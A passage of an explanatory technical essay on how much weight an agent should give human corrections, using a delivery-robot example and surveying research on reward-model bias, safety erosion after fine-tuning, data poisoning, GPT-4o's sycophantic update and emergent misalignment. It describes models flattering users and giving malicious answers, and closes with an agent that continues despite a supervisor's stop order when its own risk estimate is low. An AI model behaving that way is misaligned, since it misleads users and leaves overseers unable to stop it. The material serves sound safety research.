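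A residual reward can also be incomplete because it lacks a relevant feature. MEReQ builds the reward as a weighted sum of features that developers choose in advance. If they choose speed and smoothness but not clearance, no combination of weights rewards the robot for leaving more room. If people match the robot's speed and smoothness when they take over, the algorithm has no difference to learn from, and the whole 0.4 m fault remains. If people slow down as well as leave more room, the robot learns to slow down but still passes at 0.6 m.

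A reward is probably missing a feature if its weights have stopped changing but people still intervene as often as before. Developers can look for the feature by comparing human takeovers with the robot's own driving on quantities the reward leaves out, such as clearance, noise or time spent waiting.

Missing inputs cause similar problems. In Iavorskaia and colleagues' cable task, the robot with two cameras could not see the post while routing the cable around it. This may partly explain why it still failed more often after training than the robot with three cameras. If the delivery robot could not distinguish corridors that need an extra 0.4 m from equally common corridors that need no extra distance, its residual would be about 0.2 m in both.

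### Supervisors who share the flaw

If the people who supervise the robot also provided its demonstrations, they may regard 0.6 m as normal. They would then rarely intervene or disagree with one another, so the log would look the same as if the robot had no fault.

A shared error also limits the effect of the corrections people do make. For distances, it keeps the credibility weight below 1 however many corrections arrive. For the choice between waiting and squeezing past, suppose there is a 2% chance that all the supervisors share a misconception that favours the wrong action. Unanimous corrections can then multiply the odds of waiting by at most 0.98/0.02 = 49. If those odds start at 1 to 99, the probability of waiting never exceeds about 33%, even after a thousand corrections. The remedy is to collect corrections from a second group of people who learned their standards elsewhere.

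In RLHF, a reward model takes the place of human supervisors during training. It usually starts as a copy of a pretrained language model, so it can inherit flaws, including those of the model it is supposed to correct. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama language models. They had each one score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while a Llama-based model favoured "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences.

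Christian and colleagues then tried 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst. For the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as expected if the models differ in what they value. The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

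To see whether more preference data would remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from one Gemma and one Llama model, using the same data and settings for both. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank at first, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Across runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to overcome the difference. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons.

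If 100,000 comparisons removed nine-tenths of the gap, the credibility constant k would be about 11,000. This overstates how strongly the inherited values resist correction, because probably only a small share of the comparisons concerned love or freedom.

Another pair of reward models, trained by a different group, still showed a clear gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training included a term that preserved the original model's ability to generate text, and that term may have acted like a fixed penalty. Christian and colleagues say that finding out would take more targeted experiments.

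These experiments measure how long an inherited difference lasts, not which model has a flaw, because neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a wrong answer. But they suggest a test for flaws, in which developers train reward models from two unrelated language models on the same preferences and look for outputs that the reward models score very differently. At least one reward model must be wrong about what people prefer in those cases. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, since the language models learned from much of the same internet text.

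### Flaws that return after further training

Residual fine-tuning never removes a flaw from the prior policy. After 36 corrections, the robot passes at 0.96 m only because the residual adds 0.36 m. Suppose developers later train the same residual network for warehouses, with a penalty on large residuals and no corridor corrections in the new data. This training could remove the extra 0.36 m, and the robot would again pass at 0.6 m in the corridors. Keeping the old corrections in every training batch reduces this risk.

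Language models usually have no separate residual, but later training can weaken their corrections too. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained a billion-parameter language model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then trained it with DPO on a general set of preferences. The DPO training was not meant to make the model less safe, but the share of harmful requests it refused fell by 32 percentage points.

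Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute such losses to what they call elasticity. They argue that a fine-tuned model returns towards its pretrained behaviour when further training disturbs it. In one test, they saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each to imitate another. In all 27 comparisons, imitating an earlier version produced a lower training loss than imitating a later one. But some of the differences were tiny, and the earlier versions' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

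Their other main test is more relevant to whether corrections last. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more good examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster, and ended up worse. The decline then slowed as the models approached their pretrained behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) accepts this account and adds that the most damaging training examples are those whose answers differ most from what the corrected model would say. Developers might protect earlier corrections by leaving such examples out of later training.

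Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that the reversal works in both directions. Models that they had fine-tuned to give harmful advice also returned quickly to normal after a few steps of training on good advice. They derive a formula for how fine-tuning changes the share of good answers. One part of it, the rebound, pulls the model back from its current state. In the simplest case, where each answer is a single choice and no two answers are similar, it is:

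rebound = −a × P₊ + (1 − a) × P₋

Here a is the share of good answers, P₊ is the probability that two randomly chosen good answers are identical, and P₋ is the same for bad answers. A negative rebound pulls the model towards bad answers. Suppose 90% of answers are good and P₋ is 0.1. If the model always refuses harmful requests with the same sentence, P₊ is 1 and the rebound is −0.89. If it uses ten different sentences equally often, P₊ is 0.1 and the rebound is −0.08, about one eleventh as strong.

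To test this, Huang and colleagues trained models on refusals of varying diversity, from a single fixed sentence to refusals rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on less varied refusals lost their safety faster, even when the later training used instructions unrelated to safety. The experiments fit the formula but don't measure the rebound directly. They suggest that developers should collect corrections from many people and settings, even when the lesson is the same.

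Normal behaviour can also hide the effects of earlier training. Huang and colleagues trained a model to give safe answers, then reversed the training until its behaviour matched the original model's. The reversed model still gave the safe training answers an average probability of about 35% per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 25% for the original. It also relearned safe behaviour faster. Models that had unlearned harmful advice relearned it within a few steps, so a flaw that no longer appears in tests may still be easy to bring back.

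### Pretraining volume and the strength of the prior

Ji and colleagues' explanation of elasticity is that pretraining uses far more data than fine-tuning. They compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the larger dataset is the stiffer spring and stretches less when something pulls on both. In their model, the probabilities that a language model learns are an average weighted by the size of each dataset:

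learned probability = (D₁ × p₁ + D₂ × p₂) / (D₁ + D₂)

D₁ and D₂ are the amounts of pretraining and fine-tuning data, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities in each. This is the credibility formula with n = D₂ and k = D₁. With 3 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 10 million tokens of corrections, Z would be about 0.000003, and the corrections would have no noticeable effect.

In practice, a few thousand examples considerably changed the behaviour of Ji and colleagues' models. The formula describes a model that learns from all the data mixed together, whereas fine-tuning uses only the corrections, after pretraining has ended. Data volume therefore can't literally be k, though it might still make a prior stronger in a looser sense.

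The direct evidence for this looser claim comes from one small model, TinyLlama, at three stages of its pretraining. After 3 trillion tokens, it lost its fine-tuned behaviour faster at first than it did after 2 trillion, and the decline then slowed more. In a comparison of three model sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, larger models also lost their fine-tuned behaviour faster. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that cost kept them from testing elasticity throughout pretraining.

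In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens. After longer pretraining, random changes of the same size did more damage to a model's fit to its pretraining text, and so did fine-tuning at the same learning rate. This is evidence against the comparison with springs, in which more data would make the spring stiffer and the fit harder to disturb.

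Longer pretraining may therefore make a model more fragile in general, which could explain why TinyLlama lost its fine-tuned behaviour faster. This fragility doesn't explain why the decline then slowed near the pretrained behaviour, so elasticity may still contribute. The harm from long pretraining may also depend on model size. A model with 1 billion parameters performed worse after fine-tuning when pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion, but Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a model with 7 billion parameters.

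The order of the data also matters. Lu and colleagues made six copies of a partly pretrained model and trained each on 500 million more tokens of a different kind of text, about 1% of its training so far. They then fine-tuned all six in the same way. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on ordinary web text and the copy trained on safety text behaved almost identically, but DPO then reduced refusals by 32 points in the web copy and 24 in the safety copy. Safety text reduced the drop only when it came last. The same amount of text had almost no effect on a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, so its share of the total also matters.

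Training settings can change how easily a model learns later, even when the amount of data is the same. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models pretrained with different amounts of weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small. At each learning rate, models with more weight decay performed better after fine-tuning. The model that did best in pretraining was not always the best after fine-tuning.

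More examples of bad behaviour in the training data don't always make a flaw more persistent. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models that were trained on extra text about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI, then given identical further training. The model trained on extra text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model without extra text. The model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI also ended up below 34%, perhaps because later training can target a behaviour more easily if the model's earlier training included clear examples of it.

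Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples could change models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much other text as the smallest. This suggests that the total volume of training text doesn't determine the prior's strength. A likely reason is that the new behaviour applied in circumstances that the other text hardly covered, so the prior there was weak.

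Total volume is therefore a poor measure of a prior's strength. How much weight the prior policy deserves in a context depends on how accurate it is there, which τ² measures. How strongly it actually resists correction is a separate question, and developers can answer it by experiment. If n corrections move the agent by a share Z of the average offset, its effective constant is:

effective k = n × (1 − Z) / Z

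Suppose 16 corrections average 0.4 m more than the prior policy's distance, but the robot increases its distance by only 0.1 m. Then Z is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and the effective k is 48, twelve times the right value of 4. The prior policy therefore has far too much influence, whatever the size of its training set.

### An audit for inherited flaws

To check whether corrections carry over to new places, developers should set aside some contexts at random before training and keep the corrections supervisors make there out of the training data. Asking supervisors to demonstrate their preferred distance on randomly chosen passes is better than waiting for complaints, which would exaggerate the fault. With ten such contexts and two demonstrations in each, the average remaining offset has a standard error of about 11 cm, which is precise enough to detect a general fault of 30 cm but not one of 10 cm.

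Next, developers should run the fixed prior policy and the corrected agent in the same situations and compare their actions. Testing two contexts with faults of different sizes helps to identify the cause. In the table, the prior policy passes at 0.6 m in both contexts, but people want 1.0 m in one and 0.8 m in the other. Each context has had 36 accurate corrections unless the row says otherwise.

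| Cause | Distance where people want 1.0 m | Distance where people want 0.8 m |
|---|---|---|
| None (k = 4) | 0.96 m | 0.78 m |
| Penalty fixed at β = 0.01 | 0.80 m | 0.70 m |
| Residual limited to 0.2 m | 0.80 m | 0.78 m |
| No clearance feature in the reward | 0.60 m | 0.60 m |
| No corrections in either context | 0.60 m | 0.60 m |

A fixed penalty and a limited residual give the same result when the fault is 0.4 m but not when it is 0.2 m, because the penalty removes half of any fault while the limit affects only large ones. The number of corrections in the log distinguishes the last two rows.

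The agent also needs a test without supervision, because supervisors' rescues can hide its mistakes. If the delivery robot completes 98% of its trips with a supervisor who takes over on 15% of them, it might complete only 83% alone. A falling intervention rate can't replace this test, since the supervisors may just have become less attentive. The test could take place in a closed corridor, with staff acting as pedestrians and someone who can press an emergency stop but never steers.

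Iavorskaia and colleagues evaluated every method from the same 50 starting positions, so no method could look better just because it had easier starts. But even a method that succeeded from all 50 could still have a failure rate of up to 6%, at 95% confidence.

Developers should then copy the agent, give the copy the kind of further training it is likely to receive in use, and repeat the tests. Lu and colleagues measure the loss as the score before the extra training minus the score after it. Their web and safety copies were about a point apart before DPO and clearly different afterwards, so testing only before DPO would have missed the difference. Recording the probability that the agent gives to the old faulty action can also help, because it may rise before the agent's visible behaviour changes.

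If the same supervisors decide what counts as correct in all of these tests, the tests will miss any flaw the supervisors share. At least part of the standard should come from the people the robot passes, for instance from how often they step aside at each distance.

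## Recognising that corrections weigh too much

An agent can pass every test for inherited flaws and still be worse than before, because the corrections have replaced sound behaviour. It may copy noise in the corrections, which the credibility formula protects against. It may also exploit errors in a reward learned from them, apply a narrow lesson far outside its subject, or lose skills that nobody meant to change, and the formula doesn't protect against any of these.

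### Copying a single correction

Suppose a person corrects the delivery robot once, and from then on it keeps exactly that distance in that context. With the earlier values of s = 0.4 m and τ = 0.2 m, the formula for the expected squared error becomes:

expected squared error = Z² × 0.16 + (1 − Z)² × 0.04

| Rule after one correction | Z | Expected squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
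| Keep the prior policy | 0 | 0.04 m² | 20 cm |
| Use the credibility weight | 0.2 | 0.032 m² | 18 cm |
| Obey the correction in full | 1 | 0.16 m² | 40 cm |

Fully obeying the corrections is four times as bad as ignoring them. Even in the troublesome corridors, it is no better on average. The prior policy is off by 0.4 m there, so its squared error is 0.16 m², the same as that of full obedience.

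A robot that always copies the latest correction stays at 0.16 m² no matter how long people supervise it. If it instead gives full weight to the average of all its corrections, it beats the prior policy from the fifth correction onward.

A weight does better than the prior policy only if it is less than twice the right one. This follows from requiring the expected squared error to be below τ²:

Z² × s²/n + (1 − Z)² × τ² < τ²

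Z < 2τ² / (τ² + s²/n)

After one correction, any weight above 0.4 makes the robot perform worse than if nobody had corrected it. The error grows equally fast whether the weight is too high or too low, but when corrections are few the right weight is low, so a weight can be too high by much more than it can be too low.

An overweighted signal can also look like an improvement if the agent is judged on a single measure. In the brain-signal experiment described earlier, Kim and colleagues found that the arm had the fewest collisions at the feedback weight where it succeeded least often. It averaged 1.86 collisions at that weight and 2.54 without feedback, although the number of collisions varied between runs by far more than this difference.

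### Optimising a flawed reward

When an agent learns from people through a reward model, it searches for whatever scores highest, and high scores are more likely than others to be overestimates. If 10 manoeuvres are equally good and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be about 1.5 too high on average. With 100 manoeuvres, it will be about 2.5 too high. A more thorough search therefore finds larger apparent gains even when no manoeuvre is better than the others.

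The problem is worse when some scores are less certain than others. Banerjee and Gopalan give an example with three options in which the worst has the highest estimated reward and by far the largest uncertainty. The credibility formula lets us compare such options. Suppose the true gains of manoeuvres over the one the prior policy would choose have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A wide pass has an estimated gain of 1 with an error of 0.5. A detour, which means turning round to take another route, has an estimated gain of 2, but few people have rated it, so the error is 2. The weights on the two estimates are 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Multiplying each estimate by its weight gives an estimated gain of 0.8 for the wide pass and 0.4 for the detour, although an agent that trusted the raw scores would take the detour.

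Ordinary training does little to shrink uncertain scores. Lambert notes that most reward models have no regularisation beyond the standard loss, which always falls as the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected outputs widens. A handful of comparisons can therefore produce a large gap. Banerjee and Gopalan prove that, if the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed, a policy that moves less where the scores are uncertain is less likely to end up worse than the policy it started from. Such a policy also gains less when the scores are right.

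### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory of past conversations, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

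A modest change in weight can do this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and user ratings add 2 points multiplied by a weight. The net reward for flattery is −0.2 at a weight of 0.4 and +0.2 at a weight of 0.6. If 10% of answers were flattering before training and the KL penalty is 0.1, the share becomes 1.5% at the lower weight and 45% at the higher one.

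The tests before release missed the model's sycophancy, which none of the required evaluations measured. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user data. Those data included thumbs ratings and users' choices between answers, so they shared the bias of the new training signal. A larger trial of the same kind would have given the same misleading result with more confidence.

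The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the fault was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI later said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to block releases over behavioural problems even when user metrics look good, give testers' impressions more weight, and try an opt-in test phase for some updates.

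OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and has not given the weights, the rate of sycophantic answers, or the result of training without the ratings signal. This account is good evidence of what the tests missed, but weaker evidence that the ratings were the main cause.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect from 6,000 examples of wrong advice in any of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank. Training on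 correct answers in the same subjects did not cause emergent misalignment.

Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad examples in training sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. With 5% bad examples, the model still passed every behavioural test, but an internal feature associated with toxic characters had become more active.

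Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in models with only 0.5 billion parameters, and in a model with 14 billion parameters they found misaligned answers 40% of the time. They also produced it by training only a single rank-1 adapter, which is about the smallest addition anyone can make to a layer. An adapter, like a residual, leaves the original weights unchanged, so freezing the prior policy does not by itself keep a correction narrow.

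Other experiments found the effect less dependable. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that only one of six models fine-tuned on harmful advice became significantly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time. The training data also contained ordinary chat, which seems to have suppressed the effect in the other five. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as extremely brittle and dependent on superficial properties of the data.

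These examples were deliberately bad, and 6,000 is far more than most robots will ever receive, so the rates are weak evidence of what a few honest corrections would do. Training on harmless data written by people is a closer comparison. Wang and colleagues found that 5 to 10 steps of such training made GPT-4o slightly incoherent and mildly misaligned.

This may be partly because a broad change is easier to learn. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* compared models that gave harmful answers across subjects with models that gave them in only one, and found that the general solution was more stable and efficient. Likewise, the delivery robot may learn "leave more room" more easily than "leave more room in this type of corridor".

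The spread is still partly predictable. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far 822 test questions lay from the training data in the original model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, questions closer to the training data tended to get more malicious answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. That figure comes from averaging up to 20 questions at a time and using the most predictive layer, so distance predicts single answers less well. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the model's internal state before fine-tuning helps to predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards.

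### Why separate weights for each context are not enough

The credibility formula assumes that a correction changes behaviour only in its own context, apart from any offset that developers choose to share. If nobody has corrected the robot in a hospital lobby, Z is zero there and the robot should keep following the prior policy. But a neural network uses the same parameters in every context, so training on corridor corrections can also change what the robot does in the lobby.

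Suppose the robot works in 20 equally common contexts. It should pass 0.4 m wider in one of them and stay as it is in the other 19. Training moves the distance by δ in the troublesome context and by cδ in all the others, so the total squared error is:

(0.4 − δ)² + 19 × (cδ)²

This is smallest when δ = 0.4 / (1 + 19c²).

| Spillover (c) | Best change in the corrected context | Share of the correction |
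|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 m | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.34 m | 84% |
| 0.2 | 0.23 m | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 m | 17% |

There is no noise in this example. With the formula for the corridor alone, the weight would approach 1 as corrections accumulated, but with c = 0.5, making the full change would raise the total squared error from 0.16 to 0.76. Reducing the spillover is better than reducing the weight, because a low weight leaves most of the original fault in place.

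Real spillover does not follow the developers' contexts either. Li and colleagues reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5% by changing only the format of the training examples, such as by rewriting medical advice as code. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, and that the most influential ones differ from model to model. The number of corrections is therefore a poor guide to how far their effects will spread. A single number like c also cannot describe a model that learns to write insecure code and then recommends robbing a bank, because the harmful behaviour differs in kind from what the model was trained to do.

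### How much different methods forget

Fine-tuning can also erode skills unrelated to the correction. Researchers usually compare supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate fixed examples, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful outputs. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task at a time and tested them on others. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points.

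| Model and new task | Imitation: new task | Imitation: other tasks | Reinforcement: new task | Reinforcement: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
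| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same contrast in language models and in a simulated robot that learned to pick up a can and had to remember how to open and close drawers. They attribute the contrast to how far each method moves the model from its prior policy. Reinforcement learning stays close to the model's current behaviour, while imitation pulls the model towards the examples, however far away they are.

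To test this, they trained a small image classifier by imitation on correct labels chosen to be as close as possible to its original predictions. It forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, which suggests that staying close to the original predictions matters more than the choice of algorithm. The 96% figure quoted earlier comes from that classifier. In language models, the KL divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

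Later results weaken the explanation. When Chen and colleagues also ran their comparison on two smaller models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, or only 27% of the variation. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning also made little difference, except when the Llama models learned to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues conclude that training on the model's own current outputs is what protects old skills. Imitation caused much less forgetting when they generated new examples from the model at the start of each pass through the data.

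Where developers measure the distance also matters. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught mathematics to five models in *OPDArena* and found that changes in the models' predictions outside mathematics tracked forgetting more consistently than changes inside it. For one 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning changed predictions on mathematical text almost seven times as much as imitating a larger model's preferences did, but changed predictions on other text only a third as much. The model lost nothing in other subjects after reinforcement learning, but lost 2.7 points after imitating the larger model, even though the larger model was better at those subjects.

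Even a model's distance from the original on the old tasks may be a misleading measure of forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning kept more old ability than imitation despite a larger KL divergence from the original model. It also preserved 68% of the attention heads (small components of the network) that the original model relied on, compared with 52% for imitation. The study tested a single model with 3 billion parameters, and its reinforcement learning started from the imitation-trained version.

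A more basic objection is that these comparisons change several things at once. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) had small models learn from larger ones and varied the source of the training text and the learning rate separately. At the lower learning rate, average performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whether the text came from the small model or the large one. With the better of the two training objectives, performance on the new task was almost as good at the lower rate.

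Chen and colleagues found that imitation did not perform as well with a low learning rate as with a high one. The results may differ because Piskorz and colleagues' models learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities at each word, which gives much more information than one example answer. Human corrections are closer to example answers, so a low learning rate may reduce performance more when a model learns from them.

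How much a model forgets also depends on how well its teacher matches it. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), demonstrations from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model. A person's takeovers may be an even worse match for a robot's usual movements. A large distance from the prior policy is therefore a useful warning, but a small KL divergence in the corrected contexts does not show that the rest of the agent's behaviour is safe.

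### Warning signs and adjustments

| Sign | Likely cause | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Successive corrections in a context keep reversing direction | Noise | Increase k |
| The learned reward rises but new human judgements do not improve | Errors in the reward | Restrict changes where reward models disagree, and collect ratings of current behaviour |
| Behaviour changes in contexts without corrections | A lesson that spreads too widely | Train on accepted behaviour from those contexts, or switch the residual off there |
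| The agent fails at tasks it used to complete | Forgetting | Lower the learning rate, and train more on the agent's own outputs |

To test for noise, developers can compare each distance a person demonstrates with what the robot would have done just before learning from it. If the robot had copied each of the four takeovers at 0.9, 1.3, 0.8 and 1.0 m, the differences after the first would be +0.4, −0.5 and +0.2 m. If corrections have the right weight, then across many contexts one difference does not predict the next. A negative correlation between successive differences means that the robot overreacts, and a positive one means that it reacts too little. The correlation reaches −0.5 if the robot always copies the latest correction. With 100 pairs of corrections, the standard error is about 0.1, which is small enough to detect copying but not a slightly high weight.

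Testing the learned reward requires judges whose ratings were not used to train it, and they need to answer a different question from the one the original raters answered. Asking users whether they liked GPT-4o's answers would have missed its fault, but asking experts whether the answers were honest might have caught it.

Developers can look for spillover first in the uncorrected situations that the original model represents as most similar to the corrected ones. The most direct remedy is to penalise changes in behaviour there. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes models that learned to give bad medical advice without becoming malicious elsewhere, because a KL penalty preserved their behaviour in other subjects. Developers may also be able to repair the damage afterwards. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code,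 although a suppressed flaw may return with further training.

The same principle applies to forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that a penalty measured on the new task protects old behaviour only if the new situations resemble the old ones, so developers should measure it on a saved sample of old situations. When people have supplied demonstrations but no reward, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, give a copy of the model a demonstration and use that copy as a teacher to train the original on answers the original wrote. Compared with plain imitation, this reduced forgetting and improved the new skill. Training on the model's own outputs isn't sufficient, though, because a poorly matched teacher can still cause extra forgetting (*Denser ≠ Better*, 2026).

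One remedy for forgetting could also remove the corrections. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces most forgetting to examples that contradict a confident prediction, because they force large changes to the network. Leaving those examples out almost eliminated forgetting. But a correction is also such an example when the robot is confident in the flawed behaviour it inherited. If the robot is nearly certain that 0.6 m is right, this method would discard the takeovers at 1.0 m. Developers should therefore exempt corrections they have checked and protect the robot's other behaviour with a penalty instead.

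## When a single correction should be enough

With k = 4, the delivery robot gives a single correction a weight of only 0.2, because people steer so differently. Some corrections are far more exact. If a pedestrian tells the robot how much room they want, the answer might have a standard deviation of 0.05 m instead of 0.4 m. Then k is 0.0025 / 0.04 = 0.06, and the robot gives that one statement about the person a weight of 0.94. Even a noisy correction can be enough to change what an agent does if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

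### When passing too close is worse than passing too wide

The credibility formula treats errors in both directions alike. Suppose instead that each centimetre too close is nine times as bad as each centimetre too wide. After four corrections that average 1.0 m, the robot's estimate of the distance people want is 0.80 m, with a standard deviation of τ√(1 − Z) = 0.2 × √0.5 = 0.14 m.

To find the best clearance, consider moving one centimetre further out. This costs 1 if the robot was already far enough away and saves 9 if it was too close, so it is worthwhile as long as:

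9 × P(too close) > 1 × P(far enough)

The two sides are equal when the robot has a 90% chance of being far enough away. On a bell curve, that point is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean:

0.80 + 1.28 × 0.14 = 0.98 m

The expected loss there is 56% lower than at 0.80 m. With the same loss function, the best value is already 0.60 + 1.28 × 0.2 = 0.86 m before anyone has corrected the robot, so the four corrections don't actually have the weight of 0.95 that they may appear to have.

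| Corrections averaging 1.0 m | Estimate | Standard deviation | Best clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 m | 0.20 m | 0.86 m |
| 1 | 0.68 m | 0.18 m | 0.91 m |
| 4 | 0.80 m | 0.14 m | 0.98 m |
| 16 | 0.92 m | 0.09 m | 1.03 m |
| 36 | 0.96 m | 0.06 m | 1.04 m |

The first correction raises the estimate by 8 cm but the clearance by only 5 cm, because it also reduces the uncertainty that the margin protects against. If four corrections averaged 0.6 m, confirming the prior policy, the best clearance would fall from 0.86 m to 0.78 m.

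When passing too close is worse than passing too far away, that is therefore a reason to add a safety margin rather than raise Z. A higher Z would make the robot pass closer whenever a stray correction was low. The margin depends on the shape of the distribution, especially when one error is much worse than the other. If passing too close is 99 times as bad, the best clearance after four corrections would be 1.13 m, but four corrections provide almost no information about the most extreme 1% of cases. If a clearance of 1.13 m would put the robot into the wall, waiting may be better than passing at any distance.

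### One order to stop

Many decisions have no middle option. A coding agent either runs a command or doesn't, so even a small change in its estimate can reverse the decision.

Suppose 2% of the commands an agent proposes are harmful. Harm costs 20, and stopping costs 1 whether or not the command was harmful. Going ahead has an expected cost of 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, so the agent should continue. Then its supervisor, who stops 90% of harmful commands and 5% of harmless ones, orders it to stop. By Bayes' theorem:

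P(harmful, given the order) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.067 = 27%

Continuing now has an expected loss of 5.4, so the agent should stop, although the command is still probably harmless. The order has moved the probability of harm only about a quarter of the way from 2% to certainty, but it changes the action completely because the probability is now above 5%, where continuing has a higher expected loss than stopping.

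Obeying all of this supervisor's orders is much better than ignoring them, even though almost three quarters are false alarms. The average loss per command is 0.067 from the stops plus 0.04 from the harm the supervisor misses, or about 0.11 in total, compared with 0.4 without a supervisor.

The answer changes if the supervisor is much less reliable or if stopping would cause a large loss. A correction from a supervisor who stops half of all harmless commands would raise the probability of harm only to 3.5%, and the agent should continue. If the agent were a robot halfway across a road, where the loss from stopping might be 10, it should carry on to the kerb.

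A single order is also a better reason to pause and ask than to abandon the command. If asking a question carries a loss of 0.3 and produces a reliable answer, the expected loss from pausing to ask is 0.3 + 0.27 × 1 = 0.57, compared with 1 for abandoning the command. Obeying the order now also doesn't settle how the agent should treat similar commands later.

The calculation's weak point is that it starts from the agent's own estimate of the risk. Each order multiplies the odds of harm by 0.9 / 0.05 = 18.

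| Agent's estimate before the order | Estimate after it | Expected cost of continuing | Best action by the agent's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 5.4 | Stop |
| 0.3% | 5.1% | 1.03 | Stop |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.35 | Continue |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.04 | Continue |

An agent that puts the risk at 0.01% would stop only after three independent orders. Continuing is sensible if its estimate is right, but if the true risk is 2%, the agent is ignoring the supervisor when it needs one.

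### The off-switch game

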